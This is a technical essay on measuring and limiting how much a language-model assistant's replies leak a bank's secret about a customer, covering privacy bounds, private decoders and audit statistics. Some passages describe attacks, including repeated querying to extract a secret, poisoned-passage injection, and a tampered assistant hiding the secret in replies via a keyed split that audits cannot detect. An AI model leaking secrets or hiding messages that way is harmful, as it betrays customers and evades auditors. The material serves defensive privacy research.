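Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents*, derive a limit on ε for softmax sampling. They assume that changing the secret moves the score of every token by at most Δ, whatever the model has written so far. The argument has three steps:

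1. A token's score *z* enters the softmax formula as exp(*z*/*T*). If *z* moves by at most Δ, this term changes by a factor of at most *e*^(Δ/*T*).
2. The denominator is the sum of these terms over all tokens, so it also changes by a factor of at most *e*^(Δ/*T*).
3. The token's probability is the term divided by the sum, so it changes by a factor of at most *e*^(2Δ/*T*).

Each token therefore satisfies ε ≤ 2Δ/*T*. The probability of a reply is the product of its token probabilities, so a reply of up to *L* tokens satisfies

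ε ≤ 2Δ*L*/*T*.

With Δ = 1, *T* = 1 and *L* = 100, the limit is ε = 200. A reply could then be about 10⁸⁷ times as likely under one value of *h* as under the other, so the limit is not a useful guarantee. Lowering ε to ln 2, the figure in the "Certainly" example, would require a temperature of about 289. At that temperature, a token that scores 20 points above all the others is only 7% more likely than each of them, so the assistant would write gibberish.

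Calculating the limit also requires knowing Δ. Yang and Zhu assume a value, but finding one for a trained network would mean checking every text the model could have written so far.

Their paper also has a version that allows a small additive error in each token's probability, but it does not protect sets of outputs in the same way. Suppose a model picks evenly among 1,000 tokens when *h* = 0 and among 1,000 different tokens when *h* = 1. No token's probability changes by more than 0.001, yet anyone who sees a single token learns *h*. The version without the additive error does protect sets, because if every output is at most *e*^ε times as likely under one value of *h* as under the other, so is every set of outputs.

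### Why leakage can rise or fall with temperature

The limit on the leak falls as the temperature rises. Yang and Zhu also tested GPT-2 with two databases of security incidents that differed in one record. They drew 250 replies of each length at temperatures from 0.1 to 2, and the difference between the two sets of replies generally fell as the temperature rose. But the actual leak can grow even when the limit falls.

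In both examples, a model chooses between two tokens, A and B, and the secret *h* is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If *g* is A's score minus B's, the model chooses A with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*g*/*T*)) at temperature *T*. In the first example, *g* is +1 when *h* = 1 and −1 when *h* = 0, so the secret changes which token is more likely. In the second, *g* is 2 for one value of *h* and 1 for the other, so A is more likely either way.

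| Temperature | Gap +1 or −1: chance of guessing *h* | Gap 2 or 1: distance | Gap 2 or 1: ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 3.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 1.89 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.34 |

In the first example, lowering the temperature always increases the leak. In the second, the distance is largest near *T* = 1 and falls on either side, but ε keeps growing as the temperature approaches zero, because B becomes very rare under both values but far rarer under one. At exactly zero, B never appears and nothing leaks.

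Greedy decoding (*T* = 0) always picks the token with the highest score. It can be safe or unsafe. If the model and its hardware are deterministic, the reply to a given message is either the same for both values of *h* or reveals *h* completely.

The customer can look for a message whose greedy reply reveals *h*. Suppose *h* always lowers the gap by 1. If the gap falls from 2 to 1, the greedy reply is the same either way, but if it falls from 0.5 to −0.5, the reply changes and reveals *h*. At *T* = 1, the second message would give a distance of only 0.24. In a long greedy reply, a change of sign at one position is enough to reveal *h*. A bank that tested greedy decoding on a few ordinary messages could easily miss this leak.

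Yang and Zhu also propose choosing the temperature that maximizes the sum of a score for the reply's usefulness and a reward for higher temperature. In the second example, moving from *T* = 0 to *T* = 1 would increase both this reward and the leak. The bank should instead compare the two reply distributions at each temperature it is considering.

The common setting *T* = 1 gives little protection by itself. At this setting, the best attack by Fairoze and colleagues recovered a secret four-digit number from Claude Opus 4.6 in 82% of trials, while a blind guess would succeed once in 10,000. A bound of ε means that the replies can raise the chance of a correct guess by at most a factor of *e*^ε. The attack raised it by a factor of 8,200, so apart from sampling error, ε for the replies it used must have been at least ln 8,200, or about 9.

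### Why truncation can make ε infinite

Top-k and top-p sampling usually improve the text by excluding unlikely tokens, but they can also let a small difference in scores reveal secret information with certainty. Suppose the assistant is choosing the next word at *T* = 1. "Processing" scores 3 and "checking" scores 1, while "reviewing" scores 0.9 when *h* = 0 and 1.1 when *h* = 1.

| Next word | All tokens, *h* = 0 | All tokens, *h* = 1 | Top 2, *h* = 0 | Top 2, *h* = 1 |
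|---|---|---|---|---|
| "processing" | 79.5% | 77.8% | 88.1% | 87.0% |
| "checking" | 10.8% | 10.5% | 11.9% | 0% |
| "reviewing" | 9.7% | 11.6% | 0% | 13.0% |

Without truncation, the distance is 0.02 and ε is 0.18. With top-2 sampling, the distance rises to 0.13 and ε becomes infinite, because the model can produce "reviewing" only when *h* = 1. A customer who reads that word knows there is an investigation. Top-p sampling has the same problem, because the secret can change which tokens fall inside the cut-off.

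Truncation can also remove a leak. If a sentence is very rare for both values of *h* but a thousand times rarer for one, a rule that excludes it in both cases prevents it from leaking information about *h*. The cut-off is safe when the system chooses it without using the secret.

*Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting* (2023) requires sampling from the entire vocabulary for its privacy guarantee. According to the paper, the widely used Hugging Face library keeps only the 40 most likely tokens by default, so a developer could lose the guarantee without changing any setting.

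### Forcing a limit on the secret's influence

Δ is hard to find for a trained network, but a decoder can impose it. DP-Prompt, the system in the 2023 paper, clips every score to a fixed range before sampling. If the range has width *w*, changing the secret can change a score by at most *w*, so Δ = *w* and the softmax limit applies.

This gives a valid guarantee but poor text. *DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) tested DP-Prompt on paraphrases of court documents of up to 900 tokens. With a range of width 5, the text was garbled at every temperature tested, and the limit on ε was still about 5,100 at the highest, *T* = 1.75. A width of 50 at *T* = 0.75 gave readable text, but ε was 120,000.

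An earlier method, in *Differentially Private Decoding in Large Language Models* (2022), mixes the model's distribution with a uniform one. The model's own distribution gets weight λ, and the rest of the probability goes equally to all tokens. For a vocabulary of *V* tokens, any token's probability then lies between (1 − λ)/*V* and λ + (1 − λ)/*V*, so

ε ≤ ln(1 + λ*V*/(1 − λ)) per token.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and λ = 0.1, the limit is still 8.6 per token, even though 90% of the probability is random noise. Most of that noise falls on words that make no sense in the sentence. Newer decoders instead mix in, or start from, the distribution that the same model produces without the secret, which gives fluent text.

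### DP-Fusion: mixing answers with and without the secret

DP-Fusion protects marked words in a document while a model paraphrases it. A tagger first sorts the sensitive words into groups, such as names and dates. For each new token, the decoder then does the following:

1. It runs the model on the document with every sensitive word replaced by a placeholder of equal length, which gives a public distribution.
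2. For each group, it runs the model again with only that group restored, which gives a private distribution.
3. It mixes each private distribution with the public one, using as much of the private one as a fixed limit allows.
4. It averages the mixtures, samples a token and adds it to the text.

The limit applies to the Rényi divergence of order 2,

*D*₂(*P*‖*Q*) = ln Σₒ *P*(*o*)²/*Q*(*o*),

which is zero when *P* and *Q* are equal and grows quickly when *P* makes some output much more likely than *Q* does. The decoder limits it in both directions. Suppose the assistant would open with "Certainly" in half of all replies if it had no information about *h*. With *h* in the prompt, the probability is 0.4 for *h* = 0 and 0.7 for *h* = 1. Under a limit of 0.01 on the divergence, the decoder can use only 0.45 and 0.55. The distance falls from 0.3 to 0.1, but *h* also has less influence on the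 reply.

Two inputs count as neighbours if one contains all the words of a group and the other contains none of them. The guarantee therefore applies to a prompt that includes *h* and the public version that omits it, but the bank needs to compare *h* = 0 with *h* = 1. Those two prompts may differ from the public version in opposite directions, so the distance between them can be twice the distance the guarantee covers.

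Limits for successive tokens add up. If *D* is their total, the distance between the protected and public replies is at most

½√(*e*^*D* − 1).

With a single group and a limit of 0.01 per token, a 10-token reply has a distance of at most 0.16 from the public version, so the replies for the two values of *h* are at most 0.32 apart. At 100 tokens, the limit on the distance from the public version is 0.66. Doubling it gives more than 1, so the result no longer limits what a customer can learn about *h*.

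Thareja and colleagues report their guarantee as ε with a small additive allowance *a*, which most papers call δ:

P(*S* | with the group) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*S* | without it) + *a*,  for every set of outputs *S*,

and the same with the two sides exchanged. With *a* = 0.001, their ε ranges from 16 to 66. They measure quality by perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the words of a text higher probability. In the test on court documents, DP-Fusion scored 1.42–1.46. The original document without protection scored 1.03, and simply deleting the sensitive words scored 1.46. By this measure, the strictest setting was almost no better than deletion.

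Thareja and colleagues also tried to identify the hidden words from five candidates, where random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. Their most successful attack was right 63% of the time when the model had the full document, and 26–29% of the time with DP-Fusion. Deleting the hidden words gave a success rate of 28%, since the surrounding text still contained clues. The guarantee covers only words that the tagger marks, and an ordinary tagger missed 3.9% of the words it should have marked.

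The same mixing can protect integrity if each outside source forms its own group. In a test with one poisoned passage, attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time without protection and never with DP-Fusion at three reported limits. One of those limits, 1.0 per token, is too loose to give a useful guarantee for a long reply. The result at that limit is evidence only about the attack tested, and other attacks might still succeed.

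### InvisibleInk: averaging over many private texts

InvisibleInk, by Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, produces new text from a set of private references, for example artificial medical notes that resemble real ones. For each token, it works as follows:

1. It runs the model once without any reference and once with each of the *B* references.
2. For each reference, it takes the difference between the private and public scores and clips it to the range from −*C* to *C*.
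3. It averages the clipped differences and adds them to the public scores.
4. It chooses the tokens that may appear by looking only at the public scores. The cut-off lies 2*C*/*B* below the *k*-th highest public score, so that it also includes tokens that one private reference could have brought into the top *k*.
5. It samples one of these tokens with softmax.

The fourth step allows truncation without an infinite ε, because the secret does not affect the cut-off. In the experiments, the lower cut-off added only about ten tokens.

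Neighbouring inputs differ in one reference, which is present in one and replaced by an empty text in the other. Replacing it can move any averaged score by at most *C*/*B*, so Δ = *C*/*B*. Vinod and colleagues also use a tighter way to add up the leakage over a long text. It gives

ρ = *L*Δ²/(2*T*²),

which a standard formula converts to ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/*a*)). In the earlier example with Δ = 1 and 100 tokens, this lowers ε from 200 to about 103, with an allowance of one in a million. The improvement is much greater when Δ is small.

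For 500 tokens at *T* = 1, a guarantee of ε = 10 with that allowance requires Δ to be about 0.07. With 31 references, the decoder can clip each one's differences at about 2.3, and in one of Vinod and colleagues' examples a limit of about 1 left more than 95% of the differences unchanged. But the bank has only one secret about the customer, so *B* = 1 and the decoder would have to clip every difference at 0.07. The assistant would then write almost as if it had no information about *h*. InvisibleInk works best when many records influence the text and no single record matters much.

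Vinod and colleagues measured quality with MAUVE, a score of how closely generated texts resemble real ones. On hospital discharge notes with seven references per text, the score was 72.0% at ε = 10 and 66.9% at ε = 1. A model without private references reached 68.56%, so the references did not help at ε = 1, the stricter setting. With 31 references and ε = 10, the score was 75.0%. An older method needed about eight times as many model calls to reach a similar quality.

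### PMixED and newer work on fine-tuning data

DP-Fusion's mixing rule is adapted from PMixED, which protects the data used to fine-tune a model rather than secrets in a prompt. *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024) describes the method, which divides the private data into separate parts and fine-tunes one model on each. For every token, PMixED selects a few of these models at random and mixes each one's distribution with that of a public model, subject to a limit on Rényi divergence. It then averages the mixtures and samples the token from that average. Neighbouring datasets differ by one whole part of the private data.

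For documents with several groups, *DP-Fusion* also relies on the proof by Flemings and colleagues, but its printed formula has 4β in an exponent where the proof has 4αβ. Here α is the order of the Rényi divergence. At order 2, the proof's exponent is twice the printed one, so anyone relying on the reported ε of 16–66 should recalculate it.

With 80 models built on GPT-2, PMixED had a perplexity of 31.95 on Wikipedia text, compared with 38.63 for the public model and 25.11 for ordinary fine-tuning. The guarantee was ε = 8 with an allowance of 10⁻⁵, but it covered only 1,024 tokens in total, which would be about ten replies from the bank across all customers.

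*Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a successor that samples directly from the public model when the private and public distributions differ too much. It also calculates each token's privacy loss from how far the distributions actually differ, so tokens for which they are close use less of the privacy budget. The final ε therefore depends on the private data and the questions. When Vinod and colleagues used the method to write long texts with few references, it used up its budget after as few as ten tokens.

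In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) use a different kind of guarantee to serve many more tokens. They create 128 overlapping selections of the private data, with each record in exactly half of them, and fine-tune a model on each selection. They secretly choose one selection to count as the real one. For each token, every model votes for a candidate from a list set by the public model. The system adds noise to the real selection's vote in proportion to how much the models disagree, then publishes the winning token. If all the models agree, their votes reveal nothing about which selection is real, and the system adds no noise.

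The guarantee limits the mutual information between the published text and the choice of selection. Unlike differential privacy, it has no neighbouring inputs and no ε. At the strictest reported setting, the limit is about 0.00023 nats after a million tokens (a nat is about 1.44 bits). An observer guessing whether a particular record belongs to the real selection can then be right at most 51.08% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

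Like other limits on mutual information, this one applies to the average. Identifying the real selection completely would reveal ln 128, or 4.85 nats, so the limit by itself would allow this in about one in 21,000 sequences of a million tokens.

With GPT-2 on the same Wikipedia collection, the system kept 74% of the improvement from fine-tuning at this setting. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani also compared it with PMixED, holding both systems to the same limit on how well an attacker could guess membership. Their system kept 98% of the improvement it achieved without privacy protection, at every length from 100 to a million tokens. PMixED kept at most 56% of its own, falling to 1–3% at a million tokens, because it has to divide a fixed privacy budget among all the tokens.

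The guarantee does not stop the system from publishing private text. When some of the models had memorized a test sentence, the system produced it equally often whether or not the real model had memorized it. An observer could not tell from this which selection was real, but could still read the sentence. If the sentence had contained a customer's account number, the customer would still have lost their privacy.

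| Decoder | What it protects | Neighbouring inputs | Reported guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-Fusion | Marked words in a prompt | All words of one group present or absent | ε = 16–66, with an allowance of 0.001 |
| InvisibleInk | Reference texts in a prompt | One reference present or empty | ε = 10, with an allowance of 10⁻⁶ |
| PMixED | Fine-tuning data | One part of the data present or absent | ε = 8, with an allowance of 10⁻⁵, for 1,024 tokens |
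| Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani | Fine-tuning data | None | At most 51.08% correct guesses about membership after a million tokens |

### Letting the secret influence one choice

For a single bit such as *h*, the bank can limit the leak to one random choice instead of letting it add up over every token. Suppose staff approve two sentences that are acceptable whether or not there is an investigation, "We are processing your transfer" and "We will contact you soon". Ordinary code picks the second with probability 2/3 when *h* = 1 and 1/3 when *h* = 0. A model that has no access to *h* then turns the chosen sentence into a complete reply.

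The choice satisfies ε = ln 2, and the model cannot increase ε, whatever the reply length, temperature or truncation rule. If the model were given *h* instead, enforcing the same ε over 100 tokens with the softmax limit would require a Δ of about 0.0035 at *T* = 1, which would leave *h* almost no influence on any word. The simpler design gives a third of customers the sentence meant for the other case, so it works only if the bank can accept either sentence for every customer.

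## Count repeated runs, and test a guarantee by sampling

A customer who asks the same question fifty times and an auditor who checks the bank's claims both collect replies to find out whether *h* affects the distribution those replies came from. The auditor can run the assistant with *h* = 0 and with *h* = 1, but the customer sees replies for only one value and has to guess which.

### How guarantees add up

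Suppose the assistant starts every conversation afresh, so its runs are independent. The probability of a set of *n* replies is then a product of separate probabilities, as it is for the replies in a single transcript. If PNI holds for every message, the customer therefore learns nothing from any number of replies, even when they choose each message after reading the earlier replies.

Approximate guarantees weaken with each run. If the total variation distance is at most δ for every message, a coupling can pair the runs so that each pair of replies differs with probability at most δ. The chance that at least one of *n* pairs differs is then at most *n*δ, and so is the total variation distance between the two sets of replies. With the bound ε, each reply is at most *e*^ε times as likely for one value of *h* as for the other, so a set of *n* replies is at most *e*^(*n*ε) times as likely. Both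 rules still apply if a customer adapts their messages to earlier replies, provided that the limits for a single run hold for every message and not just on average.

In the "Certainly" channel, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.4, δ is 0.3 and ε is ln 2. After four replies, the limit on the distance is 1.2, which is uninformative because the distance can't exceed 1. After ten replies, the odds on *h* can shift by a factor of up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

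The count has to cover every reply that *h* influenced, including those from automatic retries. In the earlier design, where *h* influences only a choice between two approved sentences, ten messages bring ε to 10 ln 2 if the bank makes a new random choice for each one. If the bank instead stores the first choice and reuses it while *h* stays the same, ε remains ln 2 for all the replies together.

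Repetition also makes rare events likely. If the assistant discloses an investigation in one run out of 1,000, the chance of at least one disclosure is

1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is 1% after 10 runs, 9.5% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. The bank faces the same 63% whether one customer under investigation sends 1,000 messages or 1,000 such customers send one each.

### How quickly an attacker's error falls

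Let *P* and *Q* be the distributions of one reply for *h* = 0 and *h* = 1, and suppose both values are equally likely. A customer who always guesses the more probable value is wrong with probability

½ Σₒ min(*P*(*o*), *Q*(*o*)) ≤ ½ Σₒ √(*P*(*o*) *Q*(*o*)).

The inequality holds because the smaller of two numbers is never larger than the square root of their product. The sum on the right is the Bhattacharyya coefficient, *B*. For *n* independent replies, the sum over all possible sequences splits into *n* equal factors, so the coefficient becomes *Bⁿ*. For the "Certainly" channel,

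*B* = √(0.4 × 0.7) + √(0.6 × 0.3) = 0.953,

and the customer's error is at most ½ × 0.953ⁿ.

The same coefficient also gives a lower limit on the error. He, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Indistinguishable Agents*, prove that the distance between two sets of *n* replies is at most √(1 − *B*²ⁿ), so the customer's error is at least ½(1 − √(1 − *B*²ⁿ)). The best strategy here is to guess *h* = 1 when more than 55% of the replies open with "Certainly". The binomial distribution gives its exact error:

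| Replies | Lower limit on the error | Exact error | Upper limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9% | 35% | 47.7% |
| 10 | 10.8% | 15.8% | 31.0% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 0.1% | 0.42% |

A leak that is barely noticeable in one reply is therefore nearly complete after fifty.

He and colleagues measured this effect on a shopping agent. They built "twin worlds", in which two users make the same request but differ in private facts, and asked an observer model which world an agent's actions came from. They report the observer's advantage, which is twice its accuracy minus one. Against an ordinary agent, the advantage rose from 0.83 after one session to 0.93 after four. They then trained an agent to act alike in both worlds, which cut the advantage to 0.045 after one session and 0.094 after eight.

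They compare the last figure with 0.045 × √8, or about 0.13, which they treat as the growth their theorem allows. But the theorem limits the distance to √(2*n*(1 − *B*)), which for *n* = 1 can be far larger than the measured advantage. For example, if the rare disclosure happens only when *h* = 1, the distance is 0.001 for one reply and 0.095 for 100, while multiplying by √100 would predict only 0.01. A small advantage in one session therefore doesn't guarantee slow growth afterwards.

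### Setting up an audit

An audit of one customer message could go as follows:

1. Write two prompts that differ only in *h*, and use the deployed model, tools and sampling settings.
2. Choose the test, the number of runs and the acceptable rate of false alarms before looking at any replies.
3. Run the two versions in random order, so that a change in the provider's servers affects both.
4. Record everything the customer can see, including delays and failed runs.
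5. Compare the two sets of records, and allow for the number of comparisons.

The first step needs some care because deleting a private detail also changes the length and style of the prompt, and a difference in the agent's behaviour might then come from the length rather than the fact. He and colleagues therefore replace private details with equally detailed alternatives. But if the bank's deployed program omits a sentence from the prompt when *h* = 0, the audit has to omit it too, since the customer can exploit any difference that results.

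Details that people may not think of as inputs can also distort the comparison. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, ran Llama-3.1-8B on 400 attack cases from Agent Security Bench. Reruns with the same Python hash seed, a number that affects the order in which Python lists the items of a set, gave the same result in every case. With a different seed, 59 of the 400 results changed, because the seed determined where the attacker's tool appeared in the agent's list of tools. If the bank ran every test for *h* = 0 with one tool order and every test for *h* = 1 with another, the effect of the order would look like an effect of *h* in the audit.

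Bounite and Iklassov require that such details not change the distribution of any result, which is PNI with the detail as the untrusted input. They randomize the order of the tools, using a key that the evaluator fixes in advance. The bank could do the same for both values of *h*, unless its program lets *h* determine the order. In that case the order is part of the leak, and the audit should not randomize it.

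The fourth step matters because a test of one output can miss a leak in another. The observer's advantage was 0.02 when it saw only the ordinary shopping agent's search queries, but 0.84 when it saw the agent's messages to the store's assistant.

### How many runs to collect

Suppose an auditor wants to compare how often the assistant uses a certain opening. Let *p* and *q* be its true probabilities for the two values of *h*. The usual approximation for the number of runs on each side is

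*n* ≈ 7.85 × (*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)) / (*p* − *q*)².

With the factor 7.85, an audit raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the probabilities are equal (the significance level) and detects the stated difference 80% of the time (the power).

| Probabilities | Runs on each side |
|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.70 | about 40 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | about 385 |
| 0.50 and 0.51 | about 39,000 |

Detecting a gap one tenth the size requires about a hundred times as many runs. Many published tests of agents are too small to detect moderate leaks. *The Envelope Layer* (2026), which tests defences for language-model agents, calculates that 20 runs can reliably detect only differences of about 43 percentage points or more, and 100 runs only those of about 19 or more. It therefore treats its results from groups of 20 as descriptive only.

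Repeating each case can make an effect much easier to detect when chance changes many individual results. Bounite and Iklassov added an artificial defence effect of three percentage points to their data. For Llama-3.1-8B, a test on single runs detected it in 29.5% of simulated comparisons. When they averaged six runs per side, using a different random tool order for each run, the test detected it in all 2,000 simulations.

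For an event that should never happen, the auditor can use a simpler rule. If *n* independent runs contain no disclosure, any rate *r* with (1 − *r*)ⁿ below 5% is implausible, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n*. A thousand such runs therefore rule out rates above about 0.3%, but not a rate of 0.1%, which would produce no disclosures in 1,000 runs 37% of the time. The same rule applies to the earlier TIPNI bound, which needs a limit on failed runs. To support a limit of 1%, the bank would need about 300 runs without a failure for each value of *h* and each message it tests.

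### Tests for whole replies

If the auditor chooses one yes-or-no feature in advance, Fisher's exact test can compare the two counts. Testing for any difference at all between two sets of texts is harder, since almost every reply may be unique.

Bounite and Iklassov warn that comparing replies in pairs can miss a difference between the distributions for *h* = 0 and *h* = 1. In this test, the auditor checks whether a reply for *h* = 0 disagrees with one for *h* = 1 more often than two replies for *h* = 0 disagree with each other. In an extreme case, the assistant opens with "Certainly" in half of its replies when *h* = 0 and in all of them when *h* = 1. Both kinds of pair then disagree half the time, so the test finds nothing, although the distance between the distributions is 0.5.

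*Illusion* (2026) uses a comparison with the same weakness. It adds fake links between the agents of a multi-agent system to hide how they are connected, and then checks whether the links change the system's answers. For each task, it computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two sets of similarities: those among answers produced without the links, and those between answers produced with and without them. With a finite number of runs, chance alone makes this divergence positive, so *Illusion* corrects for it by shuffling answers between the group produced with the links and the group produced without them. This removes the bias, but the weakness remains because the comparison leaves out the similarities among answers produced with the links.

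The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) includes that missing part. It adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. In the "Certainly" example, this gives 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, while equal distributions give zero. A permutation test checks whether an observed MMD is larger than chance would produce by shuffling the replies between the two groups many times and recalculating the MMD each time.

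*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses MMD to check whether companies that host a language model serve the version they advertise. It measures similarity by counting the positions at which two texts match. In simulations with 250 replies on each side (ten 50-token replies to each of 25 prompts), the test had a median power of 77.4% at 5% significance against models with compressed weights or hidden watermarks. It was much weaker at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services for Llama models, at a cost of less than one dollar each, and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of Meta's published weights.

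The bank could use the same test, with *h* = 0 and *h* = 1 in place of the two models. But the test can miss a leaked secret because it counts matching positions, so the MMD depends only on how often each token occurs at each position, not on how tokens occur together. In the earlier example, the assistant's greeting and closing line match in formality exactly when *h* = 1. If both lines always start at the same positions, the MMD is zero even with unlimited samples. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a value of zero doesn't imply that the two distributions are equal. Counting only exact matches between whole replies would avoid this problem, but small samples may contain no two identical replies.

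Another option is to train a classifier to guess *h* and test it on new replies. Its accuracy gives a lower limit on the distance. If the test uses 1,000 new replies, half from each value of *h*, and the classifier gets 550 right, its true accuracy is above 52.4% with 95% confidence, so the distance is at least about 0.05. He et al. use a language model as the classifier. They average its answers over both orders of the two candidate profiles, because models can favour one position, and subtract the preference it shows when given no actions.

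Even in sessions where a judge model saw no disclosure, the observer's advantage was 0.23–0.29. In one such session, the agent had described a specific private fact as "a personal transition". He et al. based their training reward on the same comparison, adapting games that *AgentSecBench* (2026) uses to test whether agents leak data or obey injected instructions.

An auditor who runs 20 independent tests, one per message, at 5% significance has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing leaks. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would use 0.25%. This requires about 1.9 times as many runs per test for the same power. *The Envelope Layer* uses the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. The auditor can also search for the message that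 seems to leak most, then test that message alone on new runs. Because the final test uses none of the data from the search, it needs no correction for the discarded messages.

### Estimating the size of a leak

*LeakWatch* (Chothia, Kawamoto and Novakovic, 2014) estimates leakage from repeated runs of a Java program. The analyst marks the secret and observable values in the code. The tool then fills in the channel's table by counting how often each combination of values occurs, and estimates mutual information and min-entropy leakage. It assumes that the runs are independent and that their distribution does not change.

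The estimate of mutual information tends to be too high. With *X* secret values, *Y* outputs and no leak, it averages

(*X* − 1)(*Y* − 1) / (2*n*) nats

after a large number *n* of runs. LeakWatch therefore reports a leak only if the estimate is larger than a chi-squared test would attribute to chance. The number of runs has to be much larger than *X* × *Y*. This is easy for two values of *h* and two openings, but hopeless for complete replies. If every reply in a balanced sample is different, each appears with only one value of *h*, and the table shows a leak of one full bit even for the blind assistant.

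Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019), in *F-BLEAU*, avoid counting exact outputs. Their nearest-neighbour method guesses the secret behind a new output from the most similar outputs it has already seen. With enough examples, its error approaches that of the best possible guesser, which then gives the min-entropy leakage. The number of examples depends heavily on whether similar outputs tend to come from the same secret:

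| Simulated system | Examples needed by counting | Examples needed by nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 secrets, 10,000 outputs, similar outputs informative | 35,016 | 333 |
| Same size, different noise level | 152,904 | 152,698 |
| 2 secrets, 10,000 outputs, similarity misleading by design | 22,908 | 29,863 |

Cherubin and colleagues point out that no estimator can guarantee its accuracy for every system after a fixed number of examples. They recommend running several estimators and using the one that converges fastest. For a language model, similarity in meaning may be irrelevant to *h* if the leak is in the punctuation.

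Wang and colleagues' statistical model checking uses a sequential probability ratio test, which adds up evidence after each run and stops once the total favours one hypothesis strongly enough. In the bank's channel, each "Certainly" adds ln(0.7/0.4) = 0.56 to the evidence for *h* = 1, and any other opening subtracts ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.69. For a 1% error rate, the test stops when the total rises above 4.6 or falls below −4.6. This takes about 25 replies on average, compared with about 55 for a test of fixed length. A customer can use the same method to stop asking as soon as the answer is clear.

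The method assumes that the true value lies outside a chosen margin around the limit, called the indifference region. If the auditor sets the margin to zero, the two hypotheses become identical and no amount of evidence can separate them. Wang and colleagues used the method to show that a parallel program with 20 to 100 threads, which had far too many states to check exhaustively, violated PNI. The test needed 650–770 samples with a margin of 0.01 and 6,600–7,600 with a margin of 0.001. The result was correct in all 100 repetitions of each setting. This program had a clear leak, and a difference close to the margin would need many more samples.

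### Comparing token probabilities directly

An auditor who can read the model's scores, or logits, can avoid much of this sampling by comparing the next-token distributions for the two prompts. Suppose a one-token opening has probability 0.50 under one prompt and 0.51 under the other. The auditor can find this difference with one pass through the network for each prompt, instead of about 78,000 sampled replies. The auditor has to apply the deployed temperature and truncation rule before comparing, because customers see replies drawn after those steps.

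Complete replies still require some sampling, since the auditor can't list them all. But each sampled reply now provides more information. The auditor draws a reply *r* with *h* = 0, calculates its probability under both prompts, and records

max(0, 1 − *Q*(*r*)/*P*(*r*)).

The average of these numbers over many replies approaches the total variation distance. In the "Certainly" example, the number is 0 for "Certainly" and 0.5 for any other opening. Other openings occur 60% of the time, so the average approaches 0.3. Each number lies between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality about 740 replies are enough to estimate the distance to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, and about 18,000 are enough to estimate it to within 0.01. These figures do not depend on how many different replies the model can write, so the auditor does not need to see any text twice or choose features.

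The scores also reveal risks that would take many samples to find. At each position in a sampled reply, the auditor sees the probability of every possible next token. If "reviewing" has probability 0.001 for *h* = 1 and zero for *h* = 0, the auditor can see this before the assistant ever writes the word. But the auditor doesn't see what the model would write after a token that no sampled reply contains. A few sampled replies therefore can't establish a limit on ε, which depends on every possible reply.

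Other tests use scores from a different model. In *SNEAK* (2026), a benchmark of how well models communicate without revealing a secret word, an observer model reads a message and a list of candidate words. The benchmark gets the observer's probability for the correct word from the scores for that word's first token. This avoids sampling the observer's guesses, but it does not measure how the writer's other possible messages would have scored. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking which model a provider runs, describes a test that needs the scores of a trusted copy. For each prompt, the test ranks one reply from the provider among replies from the copy, typically 100 of them. If the two models are the same, all ranks are equally likely.

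### Why a test can refute a guarantee but not prove equality

A statistically significant difference in sampled replies refutes PNI, with a known risk of error. Finding no difference doesn't prove that PNI holds, because any finite set of replies is also consistent with a small enough leak. For example, an assistant that discloses an investigation once in a million runs passes an audit of 10,000 runs 99% of the time.

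The audit also covers only the messages that were tested. *PACE* (2026), which describes a system that controls which tools an agent may call, uses PNI up to a tolerance δ as its standard. The paper argues that evidence gathered before deployment can't establish this property, because an agent's behaviour depends on its context and no audit can list every context.

Sampling replies cannot rule out a leak that only some people can read, even for a single message. Suppose an attacker tampers with the assistant and uses a secret key to divide all possible replies into two halves that look alike. The assistant redraws each reply until it falls in the half assigned to the current value of *h*. Anyone with the key can read *h* from one reply, and the total variation distance between the reply distributions for the two values of *h* is 1. If the division is cryptographically strong and replies rarely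 repeat, no practical test without the key can tell the two sets of replies apart. Checking the model's scores would not reveal the leak either, because the redrawing happens outside the model.

The auditor can still support a limited claim. If the auditor samples 10,000 replies for each value of *h* and half of each set open with "Certainly", the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to +1.4 percentage points. The bank could then say that, for this message, *h* changes the frequency of this opening by at most about 1.4 points. A claim about all messages and all features of the reply needs a proof about how the program uses *h*.

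## Check the deployed system against the assumptions of the proof

A proof can cover every message and every feature of a reply, but only for the system it describes. The proofs above assume that the customer sees only sampled text, and that the random choices are hidden and independent of *h*. They also assume that each reply depends only on its own conversation, and that nobody can observe how long a reply takes to arrive. A deployed service can break any of these assumptions even if the bank never changes its own program, for example when the model's provider updates its servers.

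### Log-probabilities show the distribution itself

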